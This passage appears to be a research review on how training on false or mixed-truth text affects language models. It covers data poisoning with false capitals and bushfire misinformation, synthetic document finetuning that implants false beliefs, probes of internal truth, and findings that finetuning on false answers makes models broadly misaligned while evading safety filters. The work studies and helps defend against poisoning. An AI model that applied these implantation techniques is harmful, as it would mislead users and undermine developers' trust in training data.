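| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

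In the direct test, the models favoured the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time, but false training made the game end on that capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. Part of this gap comes from the game's rule, which corrects any single wrong answer, but most of it was already present in the individual answers. On questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest model gave the answer that fit the false one only 42% of the time after false training, compared with 27% to 29% after true training.

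The form of the question seems to matter more than the number of options. When the smallest model had to complete a sentence with one of the eight cities, it still chose the false capital 94.5% of the time. Completing a sentence about a capital is much closer to the training text than judging whether a capital belongs to a list. Much of what the model learned may therefore be how to continue that kind of sentence.

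A small follow-up is consistent with this. A model that had learned that London is the capital of France still answered with the euro when asked only for the currency used in France's capital. When asked to name the capital first, it wrote "London" and then "Pound Sterling". Only four prompts passed all the checks for a fair comparison, but all four showed this pattern.

### Facts that pass the direct test

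Training on false text can also affect a model's decisions about facts it still gets right. For two of the Qwen models, the training data kept 465 true statements about each country. With 500 false statements added, a poison ratio of 52%, the models preferred the false capital in 18 of 33 cases. With 1,000, a ratio of 68%, they preferred it in all 33.

In the smallest model, the 15 cases that passed at the lower dose still accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the model's pick changed from the true capital to the false one. The model's preferences had shifted slightly further in these cases than in those that failed. After true training, the false capital's probability per token was about a hundred-millionth of the true capital's. After false training, it rose to 86% of the true capital's, but the true capital still ranked first, so the test recorded no change.

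Rankings can also miss false statements. In small tests on three models, some responses named the false capital even though the true one had scored higher. No response named the true capital when the false one had scored higher.

Training on false text also led models to pick cities that were neither the true capital nor the false one. Gemma-2-9B picked the false capital 10 points more often but the true one 26 points less often. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best overall match may be a third city. A test that counts only "Berlin" answers would miss these errors.

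### How 183 people became 183 arsonists

Tian and Rizoiu then turned to real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. On 6 January 2020, police in New South Wales reported that they had taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related offences since early November, some of whom received only cautions. They had charged 24 people over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts kept the real number but falsely claimed that "183 arsonists were arrested".

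The researchers trained a small Qwen model on excerpts from these posts, to which they added the date of the police report and the period it covered. (The model is Qwen3.5 in the main text but Qwen2.5-1.5B in the appendix.) This is one of the few experiments with mixed documents, since a false claim appeared in the same passage as accurate details. But it doesn't isolate the effect of mixing, because no version of the model was trained on the false claim without the accurate details.

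The researchers trained a second version on corrected posts and a third on neutral background text. All three training sets also included accurate passages about the police action, one of which used the figure of 183 correctly. The researchers trained each version three times and gave each trained model 12 prompts, such as a request for a short news brief. Two people labelled the answers without knowing which training each model had received.

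| Training text | Answers that assert arson arrests | Answers with a wrong number of people charged |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

Thirteen of the 15 false assertions came in reply to questions that didn't mention arson. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183, so a search for "183" would have missed the other eight. Some of those told the same story but gave a different number, as in "13 people were arrested for arson".

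The corrected posts prevented most false claims about arrests, but the models trained on them often gave the number of people charged as 14 instead of 24. The three models trained on false posts produced claims of arson arrests in 5, 2 and 8 of their 12 answers each. This variation between runs makes the exact rate uncertain, but no model in the other two groups produced such a claim more than once.

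### The number and the wording

The posts had changed both the number of people and what had happened to them. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers wrote new passages that combined either number with either wording. They again trained three models on each combination and asked each model four questions.

| Number in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers that assert arson arrests | Answers that give 183 |
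|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 | arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 | charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 | arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The models learned the number and the wording separately. The second row is the most troubling for fact-checkers, because the models learned the false story from passages that gave the correct number. The arrest wording also displaced the accurate account. Models that had read about arrests never described people as charged, while models that had read about charges did so in at least half of their answers.

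On the 12 earlier questions, the difference between the arrest claim and the number was larger. Models trained on the arrest wording asserted arson arrests in 14 to 16 of 36 answers, while those trained on the number 183 repeated it in 4 of 36. Models therefore seem to retain the story better than the number. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because an answer can express the arrest claim in many ways but must give exactly 183 to count as repeating the number.

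The false figure, 183, also became less common in replies as training continued, but the errors that depended on it did not. The researchers asked models trained on the Facebook posts how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, then checked whether each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true figure, 24, exceeds neither. Between an early checkpoint and the last one, replies of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3, while wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Most of the early replies of 183 had changed to 133, which also exceeds both thresholds. The posts can't explain all of this, because models trained on neutral text also drifted towards 133 and ended with 68 wrong results. Models trained on corrected posts ended with 48.

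### What later correction repaired

The corrected posts show what happens if a model reads an accurate version instead of a false one. Tian and Rizoiu used the capitals to study the separate problem of correcting a model that has already learned a falsehood.

Further training without the false statements didn't correct the model's answers. After 2,048 more training steps on geography texts that never mentioned the affected countries, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gave the false capital in 146 of 165 answers, up from 121. Training on the true statements restored correct answers to direct questions, but its effect on the game depended on how the researchers had poisoned the model.

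One study replaced all the true statements about the chosen countries with false ones. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but in the game they picked it only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. Models that had never read the false statements scored 88.4% after the same correction.

To separate the effect of correction from that of further training in general, the researchers compared it with equally long training on unrelated text:

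(poisoned, corrected − poisoned, unrelated text) − (clean, corrected − clean, unrelated text),

where each term is the percentage of correct picks. The result was −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 points in the three runs, so correction hurt the poisoned models far more than the clean ones.

The corrected models had lost the ability to answer the game's questions. They answered "true" about half of the time, whether or not that was correct. A lingering belief in the false capitals doesn't explain this, because the corrected models picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, and before correction they had picked the true one more than 80% of the time. Why correction caused the loss is unclear. The finding also comes from only one small model, because in similar tests on Llama and Gemma, correction damaged the clean models too.

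In a second study, where the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they usually would on the web, correction worked much better. The models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of direct comparisons and picked it in 82.7% of games, compared with 88.8% before correction. Some traces of the poisoning remained. The models preferred the true capital less strongly than corrected models that had never been poisoned. When told to play as if the false capital were correct, they picked the false capital on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the never-poisoned models.

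## After training on false claims, does the model represent them internally as true?

Tian and Rizoiu's models nearly always preferred the false capital in a direct test, but the false capital seldom decided the outcome of the guessing game. Answers alone can't show whether such a model treats the claim as true or has only learned to produce it. To find out, researchers have implanted false claims in models and then examined the models' hidden states.

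### Building a world in which the claim is true

Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on many generated documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used this method to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time.

The researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including the claim's background, evidence and consequences. A language model then generated ideas for documents that might exist in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, wrote them and revised them once. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for every claim. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web texts because models trained only on the synthetic documents tended to bring up the implanted claim when answering unrelated questions.

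The documents about the flood at Esterby might include an engineer's report on the open gates, a lawsuit against the mayor and a textbook chapter that uses the case as a warning. Many would be written on the assumption that the mayor had ordered the gates left open.

Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims into four levels of plausibility. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its original training data ends.

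| Level | Example of a false claim | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing the model has read |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | News reports in the training data |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
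| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of the distance | Basic science |

The model usually began to give the false version in its answers after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Additional documents helped most with egregious claims. The best predictor of success was the probability the original model assigned to the false answer in a multiple-choice question, which explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests.

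### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues call a belief deep if the model applies it in related tasks (generality), keeps it when challenged (robustness) and represents it internally like genuine knowledge.

One of the egregious claims was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether such claims generalized, the team asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each reply fit the false or the true version. Implanted claims influenced replies in all three kinds of task, though egregious ones did so less reliably.

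With the number of documents held constant, models trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on indirect ones. This may partly explain why Tian and Rizoiu's false capitals had so little effect on the game, since their models had learned the capitals from short, similar statements. The capital of France is also basic knowledge, which makes a false version harder to implant.

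To test how robust the implanted beliefs were, the researchers told the model it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find errors in a text that stated the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns. Most of the beliefs survived, but the egregiously false ones were fragile. The model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

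Longer reasoning made little difference. When the team repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens, the model switched from one version to the other in at most 10% of its replies.

A finetuned model could behave this way by only pretending to believe the claims. To test this, the team told the original model to pretend that a claim was true, then put it in situations where the false answer would cause real harm. For subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff, the original model gave the false answer much less often than the finetuned model did, so the finetuned model wasn't just pretending, at least for those claims.

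### What the probes showed

The team fitted an ordinary truth probe to 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects. They applied it to the true and false versions of each implanted claim and counted how often it classified the false version as true and the true version as false. After synthetic document finetuning, the probe reversed the two in most cases for all but the most egregious claims, so training had changed how it classified both versions.

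But the probe gave similar results when the researchers merely put the false claim in the original model's prompt. Models given a claim only in their prompt often abandoned it when challenged, so an ordinary probe reading isn't enough to establish a deep belief.

In a second, stricter probe test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics that they had not trained it on. They fitted a probe to 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe could therefore use any direction that separated false claims from true ones across topics. The implanted true claims served as a control, because a probe that only detected recent synthetic training would have labelled them false too.

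This probe detected none of the false claims about events after the cutoff and missed three of the five about events before it. It could still distinguish the less plausible false claims from genuine knowledge.

The claims about earlier events are better evidence that training replaced a belief. For events after the cutoff, the original model had no knowledge to replace, and it often preferred the false version before any training, because the team had chosen surprising real events and a version in which they never happened seemed likely. But three out of five is a small sample, and the team left the ordinary web texts out of this experiment to save computing time.

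Even when the probe detects a claim, the model may not disbelieve it. When the researchers broke the probe's direction down into features, some responded to conspiracy theories and false geography, as expected, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to how normal something was. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have partly detected their tone.

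### A probe can detect the training instead of the belief

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) shows that a near-perfect probe can be misleading. Zolfaghari finetuned two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. Probes could identify which copy the hidden states came from with an AUROC of at least 0.9997.

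Zolfaghari also finetuned two further copies on random sets of examples, unrelated to whether the training was correct or wrong, and probes separated those almost perfectly too. Being able to separate copies trained on correct and wrong examples therefore doesn't by itself show that training on falsehoods leaves a clear internal mark of dishonesty. But the direction that distinguished the control copies overlapped little with the one that distinguished correct from wrong training (less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the general effects of finetuning probably don't explain the whole result.

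A second check weakened the result more. The AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded questions, barely better than guessing, so the direction depended mainly on the questions' wording. Zolfaghari points out that the experiment doesn't test whether the model trained on wrong answers still represents the correct ones. It therefore isn't evidence that the belief survived or was replaced. It also didn't mix true and false claims, within or across documents.

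### Looking for words like "false" inside the model

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) read hidden states without a truth probe. They wanted to train one model to believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about roughly a thousand claims, most of them false, and put each document's claim in the tag before the document. They then put new false claims in the tag.

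The experiments measured belief from the model's answers, counting a reply only if it relied on the claim and never named the prompt as its source. On simple questions, 9% of the original model's replies met this criterion, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. When a user contradicted them, these beliefs were weaker than those from synthetic document finetuning. A 27-billion-parameter model also relied on the claims in most cases, but it usually cited the prompt, so it met the full criterion at most 20% of the time.

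To read the model's internal states, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that Churina and colleagues used. It passes a middle layer's hidden state through a fitted linear map that approximates how that layer influences the final one, then converts the result into scores for words. The researchers measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in these scores as the model worked through an answer.

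These words appeared much more strongly when the original model's prompt contained a false claim than when it didn't. After synthetic document finetuning, they barely appeared for the implanted claim but still appeared for other false claims. This agrees with Slocum and colleagues' finding that training can change how a model represents a particular claim. In the model trained with tags, a false claim in the tag looked much like a true one.

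The lens results warrant caution. The researchers fitted the lens to the original model, so it may read a finetuned one less accurately. Training also reduced the falsity words for false statements outside the tag, though by less. And a model may stop producing these words internally without coming to believe the claim.

Synthetic document finetuning on a single false claim also made models worse at telling real names from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking models whether names such as Hogwarts or the made-up Ondari River were real or fictional, and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. The model trained with tags kept most of this ability. The side effect matters for any measure of truth because some of the change after synthetic document finetuning may be in how the model distinguishes real from fictional things in general. That can't explain all of the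 change, since the finetuned models still showed signs of falsity for claims they had not learned.

The researchers further trained the tag model by rewarding replies that used the claim without mentioning the prompt. This raised the measured belief rate on several tests, but they concede that the model might only have learned not to mention its source. Their data included some documents about true claims as well as some about false ones, but they didn't study the effect of mixing them.

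### Asserting a claim that the model still represents as false

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied models that state a falsehood while the true version still ranks higher internally. They asked whether this conflict makes models more broadly misaligned, giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to their training.

One study finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted by how wrong they were. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. None of the training answers had harmful content. Across all four subjects, the finetuned model was more misaligned when the original model had assigned the wrong answers a lower probability.

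The team then turned to single facts, such as the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum. They kept 12 facts for which a truth probe showed that the original model clearly favoured the true version. For each fact, they had the model answer 120 everyday questions under two different instructions.

In the "instructed-false" version, the researchers prompted the model to answer questions about Britain and the EU incorrectly, as if Remain had won, and never to admit that this was false. In the "immersive-false" version, they described a world in which Remain had won, including the events that followed, and told the model that it knew this to be true. They removed the prompts before finetuning, so the model learned only from the questions and answers, and any difference between the results must come from how the answers were written.

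To measure how much of the original belief remained, they used a truth probe and calculated

margin = (average score of the true statements − average score of the false statements) / standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts.

As an invented example, suppose statements that Britain left the EU score 2.0 on average, statements that it stayed score 0.5, and the standard deviation is 1. The margin is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which allows comparison between facts. Here the margin is 1.5, so the model still represents the true version as truer. If training changes the averages to 0.8 and 1.2, the margin becomes −0.4 and the model represents the false version as truer.

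All the models asserted the false claim in their answers. Among those trained on instructed-false answers, models in which the true fact retained a larger margin tended to be more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. The team treats one fact, about Pluto, as an exception because the model for that fact was more misaligned than the margin would predict.

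Immersive-false training pushed the margin below zero for most facts. It also produced less misalignment than instructed-false training for all 12 facts on the first set of questions and for 11 on the second, with one tie. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the coherent story gives the model something to believe, so its assertions conflict less with its internal representations.

The comparison between the two versions is more persuasive than the correlation because it holds the fact constant, and facts differ in other ways that might affect misalignment, such as how absurd the false version is. But the margin doesn't explain the whole difference between the versions, since misalignment rose more slowly after immersive-false training even at the same margin. The answers also differed in wording, and a model told to answer "incorrectly" may write answers that teach something besides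 the false claim.

The earlier experiment with wrong answers makes the explanation harder to assess, because its measures of belief gave conflicting results. The worse the training answers were, the less the probe could distinguish them from true ones, but the model still gave the true answers higher probability in multiple-choice questions. Misalignment therefore rose in that experiment as the probe results moved towards the false version, whereas in the other experiment it was highest where they still favoured the true version. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe both patterns as internal inconsistency. The evidence that a surviving belief causes misalignment therefore depends on how one measures whether the belief has survived.

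A developer could easily miss the problem when checking the data. Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta, flagged at most 2.2% of any single-fact training set. Readings of the original model's hidden states showed traits such as dishonesty in the false data, but at similar levels in both versions, so a developer couldn't use them to tell which version would do more harm.

These models learned from questions and answers. The researchers did not test synthetic document finetuning or vary how true and false claims were mixed within or across documents.

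### How closely synthetic documents resemble mixed ones

Slocum and colleagues' training texts come closest to mixed documents among these studies. Their description of a world in which traders unconsciously follow the Fibonacci sequence includes true details, such as the golden ratio being about 1.618 and percentages that some real traders use. It also includes an invented economist, an invented study of 14 million trades and an invented hedge fund.

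Their false claims about recent events also keep part of the truth. The documents describe a real August 2022 vote on an abortion amendment in Kansas, but report that voters approved it by 52% to 48% when they actually rejected it. The bushfire posts that Tian and Rizoiu studied similarly kept the real police figure but changed what had happened to the people.

In synthetic document finetuning, however, most of the supporting detail is false too, because its purpose is to make the main claim fit. For example, the Kansas documents add that the vote triggered a ban on abortions after six weeks. A propagandist can instead surround one false claim with accurate details that any reader could check. Those details may support the false claim, have nothing to do with it, or contradict it.

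Slocum and colleagues found that beliefs became stronger when they revised the documents to match the description of the false world more closely and to state its claims more directly. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less. The documents mixed true and false claims, but the researchers did not vary the share of accurate statements, so their results do not measure the effect of mixing.

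### Which outcome is likelier after mixed documents?

A model that has learned to repeat a false claim may have replaced its earlier belief, or it may still hold that belief while asserting the claim. The table shows what to expect in each case from a model that had good information about Esterby before it read that the mayor ordered the gates left open.

| Test | The false belief has replaced the true one | The true belief survives |
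|---|---|---|
| Direct question about the gates | Blames the mayor | Blames the mayor |
| Challenge to the answer | Usually keeps it | Gives it up more readily |
| Related task, such as a timeline of the flood | Relies on the false claim | Often relies on the true version |
| Probe margin for the true version | Zero or negative | Positive |

Models can also fall between the two, as the one trained on the false law of gravity did. If there are too few documents, the model may not learn the claim at all.

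No study has examined models' hidden states while varying how much accurate text surrounds a false claim, so what follows is an inference. If a mixed document makes a plausible false claim and its other statements fit that claim, the model seems more likely to replace its earlier belief than to keep it. The document presents the claim as part of a coherent account, as the immersive-false answers did, and contains no sign that its author was deliberately giving wrong answers. Propagandists also tend to need plausible claims, and Slocum and colleagues' probes were least able to distinguish those from genuine knowledge. For an obscure event such as a local flood, the model may have no earlier belief to replace.

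There is less evidence that a false claim replaces the model's original belief when it contradicts something the model has read many times. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, egregiously false claims remained distinguishable from true ones even after training on 40,000 documents that all agreed with each other. Churina and colleagues suggest that false passages mainly alter the late layers. If they are right, that would also suggest that the model keeps its original belief about well-known facts such as capitals. Web data would include accurate documents alongside the false ones, which should help the model retain the true version.

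Accurate statements inside the document could have the same effect if they conflict with the false claim. An article might blame the mayor for leaving the gates open and then quote a control-room log that shows them shut. A model that learns both may end up with two conflicting accounts instead of one that replaces its earlier belief.

Documents that mix true and false claims at random are less likely to replace a belief than documents that target it, because unrelated errors don't describe a coherent world. The model would see each false claim in only a few documents, next to statements that neither support it nor depend on it. The model might become less confident in its answers without adopting any particular falsehood.

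We can't yet conclude that mixed documents make a model broadly misaligned when they leave its true belief intact. In Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiments, the model learned to give false answers in its own voice as an assistant. By contrast, a model trained on news articles learns to continue other people's text, and it can predict a false sentence in an article without asserting it to a user.

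## Do models discount unreliable sources, or do accurate passages lend credit to false ones?

Suppose a model trains on the article about the flood in Esterby, in which one of the six sentences is false. If the model detects the error, it might give less weight to the other five sentences. If it doesn't, the five correct sentences might make the false one more credible.

Both effects can follow from the same rule. Take the careful and careless writers from the earlier example, who each produce half of all articles and get 75% and 25% of their claims right. A reader checks five claims in an article and can't check the sixth:

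| Correct claims among the five | Chance that the writer is careful | Chance that the sixth claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% | 74.8% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 73.2% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 26.8% |

Before checking anything, the reader would put the chance at 50%. Five correct claims raise it by almost 25 points, and a single error among the five reduces that gain by less than two points. A propagandist who tells one lie that readers can't check therefore keeps nearly all the credibility gained from the accurate sentences.

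Experiments on people support both effects. *The news we use*, a review of how psychologists select fake news for their studies, describes two such experiments. Altay and colleagues varied the share of fake headlines between 17% and 83% and found that people trusted the media less when the share was higher. Orchinik and colleagues found that people who saw mostly real news were worse at detecting the fake items. These experiments don't show whether anything similar happens when a language model trains on text.

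### Two tags with different track records

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave what they believe is the first clear demonstration that ordinary training can change how much a model learns from later text. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, called aliases. Short texts called definitions linked each alias to a person, and every definition began with one of two tags. The tags were random strings too, so the model could only learn from the training data which one to rely on. In this example, "kvmpqa" and "tzrwlo" stand for the tags:

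| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, definition | kvmpqa xyz Cleopatra | tzrwlo abc Socrates |
| Stage 1, what the questions and answers imply | xyz was a queen | abc lived in the UK |
| Stage 2, definition | kvmpqa bgn Darwin | tzrwlo qwe Curie |
| Test | Does the model answer that bgn was a scientist? | Does the model answer that qwe was a scientist? |

In the first stage, the definition of xyz as Cleopatra helps the model predict the answers about xyz, but the definition of abc as Socrates doesn't help with the answers about abc, because they don't fit Socrates. The second stage contains only definitions, for new aliases and new people. It has no questions to answer, so treating the tags differently doesn't help the model during this stage.

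Over 20 runs, Pythia-2.8B still answered questions about the new aliases correctly more often when the definition had the reliable tag. The researchers call the differences "small but significant". The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. The gap first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters, and it also appeared in Llama 2 7B. The model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them.

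This is limited evidence that the model learned to trust the reliable tag. On the direct questions about names, it did even better with definitions that carried a third tag it had never seen before than with those that carried the reliable tag, and the researchers don't know why. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran a test closer to propaganda, in which the reliable source made some errors. In the first stage, the reliable tag was right about only a fraction of its aliases, and the unreliable tag was wrong about the same fraction. When that fraction was 50%, the tags had no effect on what the model absorbed. At 95%, the model absorbed false definitions from the mostly reliable source more than true ones from the mostly unreliable source, so a source's record outweighed the evidence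 about the individual claim.

The researchers offer a partial explanation. After the first stage, a training step that makes "kvmpqa bgn Darwin" more probable also tends to push answers about bgn towards Darwin, and this side effect is weaker for the other tag. They confirmed the difference by comparing the directions of the weight changes before the second stage began. They also fitted probes to test whether the model, when answering, still represented which tag had introduced an alias. The probes failed for definitions in the usual word order, so the model probably doesn't look up a claim's source when it uses the claim.

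Each definition was a separate training text, so the experiment mixed true and false claims across documents. Belief here means the model's answers.

### When two sources contradict each other

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund and colleagues found a much larger effect when two sources disagreed. They finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included unattributed descriptions that matched one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots do.

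| How often TechNews was right | How often the model's answer matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model sided with one outlet 92% of the time, even though that outlet was wrong about one chatbot in four. It mostly favored the outlet with the better record instead of dividing its answers in proportion to the outlets' records. If TechNews had been wrong just as often about the remaining chatbots, the model would have repeated most of its errors.

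The effect may be larger than in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment because the model had to choose between two accounts of the same chatbot, whereas each of their aliases had only one definition. Model size may also contribute, since GPT-3 is about 60 times as large as Pythia-2.8B. In both experiments, the true and false claims were in separate documents.

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked whether models already have such preferences from pretraining. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting biographies in different styles. After finetuning Llama 2 7B on both, they counted how often the model gave a higher probability to facts from one style than to the conflicting facts from the other. A result of 50% would mean no preference.

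| Comparison | Share of facts for which the first style won |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |

The preference for newspapers over novels was just as strong when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the model wasn't simply favouring text that resembled the test. In the Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size and reached 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters.

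To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues attributed conflicting biographies to two invented newspapers. For some of the people, they added unattributed biographies that agreed with one newspaper or the other. The model favoured neither newspaper when both had equal support, but when one had more, it also preferred that newspaper's version for people who had no unattributed biographies.

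The model therefore learns to treat a source as reliable when it agrees with the rest of the training data. A group of sources that repeat the same falsehoods could then count as reliable, just as it could count as one of the truthful personas that Joshi and colleagues proposed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also warn of this, and name conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings as possible causes. The model would also treat a site that mostly reprints accurate news as reliable, and so could believe a false story published there.

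### Warnings that hardly worked

These models had little besides the tag, the outlet or the style by which to judge reliability. Slocum and colleagues tested whether apparent reliability matters in synthetic document finetuning by having a language model rewrite the documents in several ways. It made no difference whether the people and institutions in them were real and well known, invented but believable, or absent. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change caused the drop.

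This may not contradict the studies of competing sources. Slocum and colleagues' documents all agreed with one another, so even when they were made less credible, nothing else in the new training data contradicted them. A model that prefers one account to another by 60% to 40% may show that preference only when the training data contains both.

The team then labelled the documents as false. One warning stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer one also identified which parts were untrue. A third called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The warnings weakened belief only in egregious claims, such as the false law of gravity. Models believed more plausible claims about as much as they did without the warnings.

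An instruction to pretend had more effect:

| What the researchers added | Where | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that the text is false | Documents | Weaker for egregious claims only |
| A warning that the text is false | Chats | Weaker for egregious claims only |
| An instruction to pretend the claim is true | Documents | None left for egregious claims, weaker for others on one test |
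| An instruction to pretend the claim is true | Chats | None left for any kind of claim |

The researchers removed the instruction before testing, so the models were answering normally again. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role without changing its usual answers. The same instruction protected the model less with documents, which may be because a document gives the model no role of its own to play.

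These experiments show that a model can learn a plausible falsehood from a text explicitly labelled as false. But they labelled whole texts and didn't vary the share of true claims within them, so they don't show what happens when a model has to find the errors in a mixed document without labels.

### Recognising a falsehood without discounting it

When Slocum and colleagues asked models whether the labelled documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised them as false. The original Llama model also rated many of the unlabelled documents as obviously machine-written, but its beliefs still changed after training on them.

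A model that can recognize an unreliable document when asked may still learn the document's claims in training. When the model answers a question about the document, it processes the warning and the claim together, so the warning can change the answer. But if the text after a warning reports that voters in Kansas approved the abortion amendment, a training step makes those words more probable, even if the model would have called the document untrustworthy.

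Every document about the false claim carried the warning. The model could in principle learn to expect the claim only after a warning, but no example penalised it for repeating the claim without one. Similarly, Clarke and colleagues first trained on lists of numbers only for Michael, and their model tied its behaviour to the name only after they added lists for other users. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first stage, by contrast, the questions and answers penalised the model for relying on statements tagged unreliable. A warning might therefore work better if the same training data also contained accurate, unlabelled articles about the claim, though Slocum and colleagues didn't test this.

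People show a related gap between how credible they find a source and how much they believe its statements. In one experiment in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants rated fake sources as not very credible, yet believed statements from them as readily as statements with no source.

Models also discount unreliable sources imperfectly when the source is given in their input. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information from different sources. The models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models respond more to a source's popularity than to its reliability. Models were better at accepting good corrections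 and rejecting bad ones on subjects they already knew well.

Telling a model that a source is unreliable doesn't always stop the source from influencing it. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), researchers told models to ignore an unreliable source when summarising two texts. When the reliable text came from Reuters and the other from an unknown source, the unreliable text still influenced 43% of summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that two models moved towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 0%, which should count against that answer.

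None of these four studies trained a model on the conflicting text. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to rely on claims in a special tag, which is the clearest recent case of a model learning to treat something as a sign of credibility. With further training, the model also came to believe new false claims presented as news articles or policy documents. But the tag worked on claims in the prompt, so the result doesn't confirm that models learn more from reliable sources during training. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the two-stage experiment on a large current model.

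### True claims and claims that sound true

A model can discount a source for its errors only if it detects them. Tests by Wen and colleagues suggest that models do this inconsistently for the errors that matter most. They tested 564 claims that were either surprising truths, such as "Silver is a better conductor of electricity than copper", or common misconceptions, such as "Frogs are reptiles".

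Judging these claims by truth gives the opposite answer from judging them by plausibility. Apertus, another open model, switched between the two across checkpoints, as OLMo3 did. The same kind of switching occurred in one of the team's arithmetic tests, where the larger OLMo3 model went from 81% correct to 0% and back to 82% within 40 billion training tokens.

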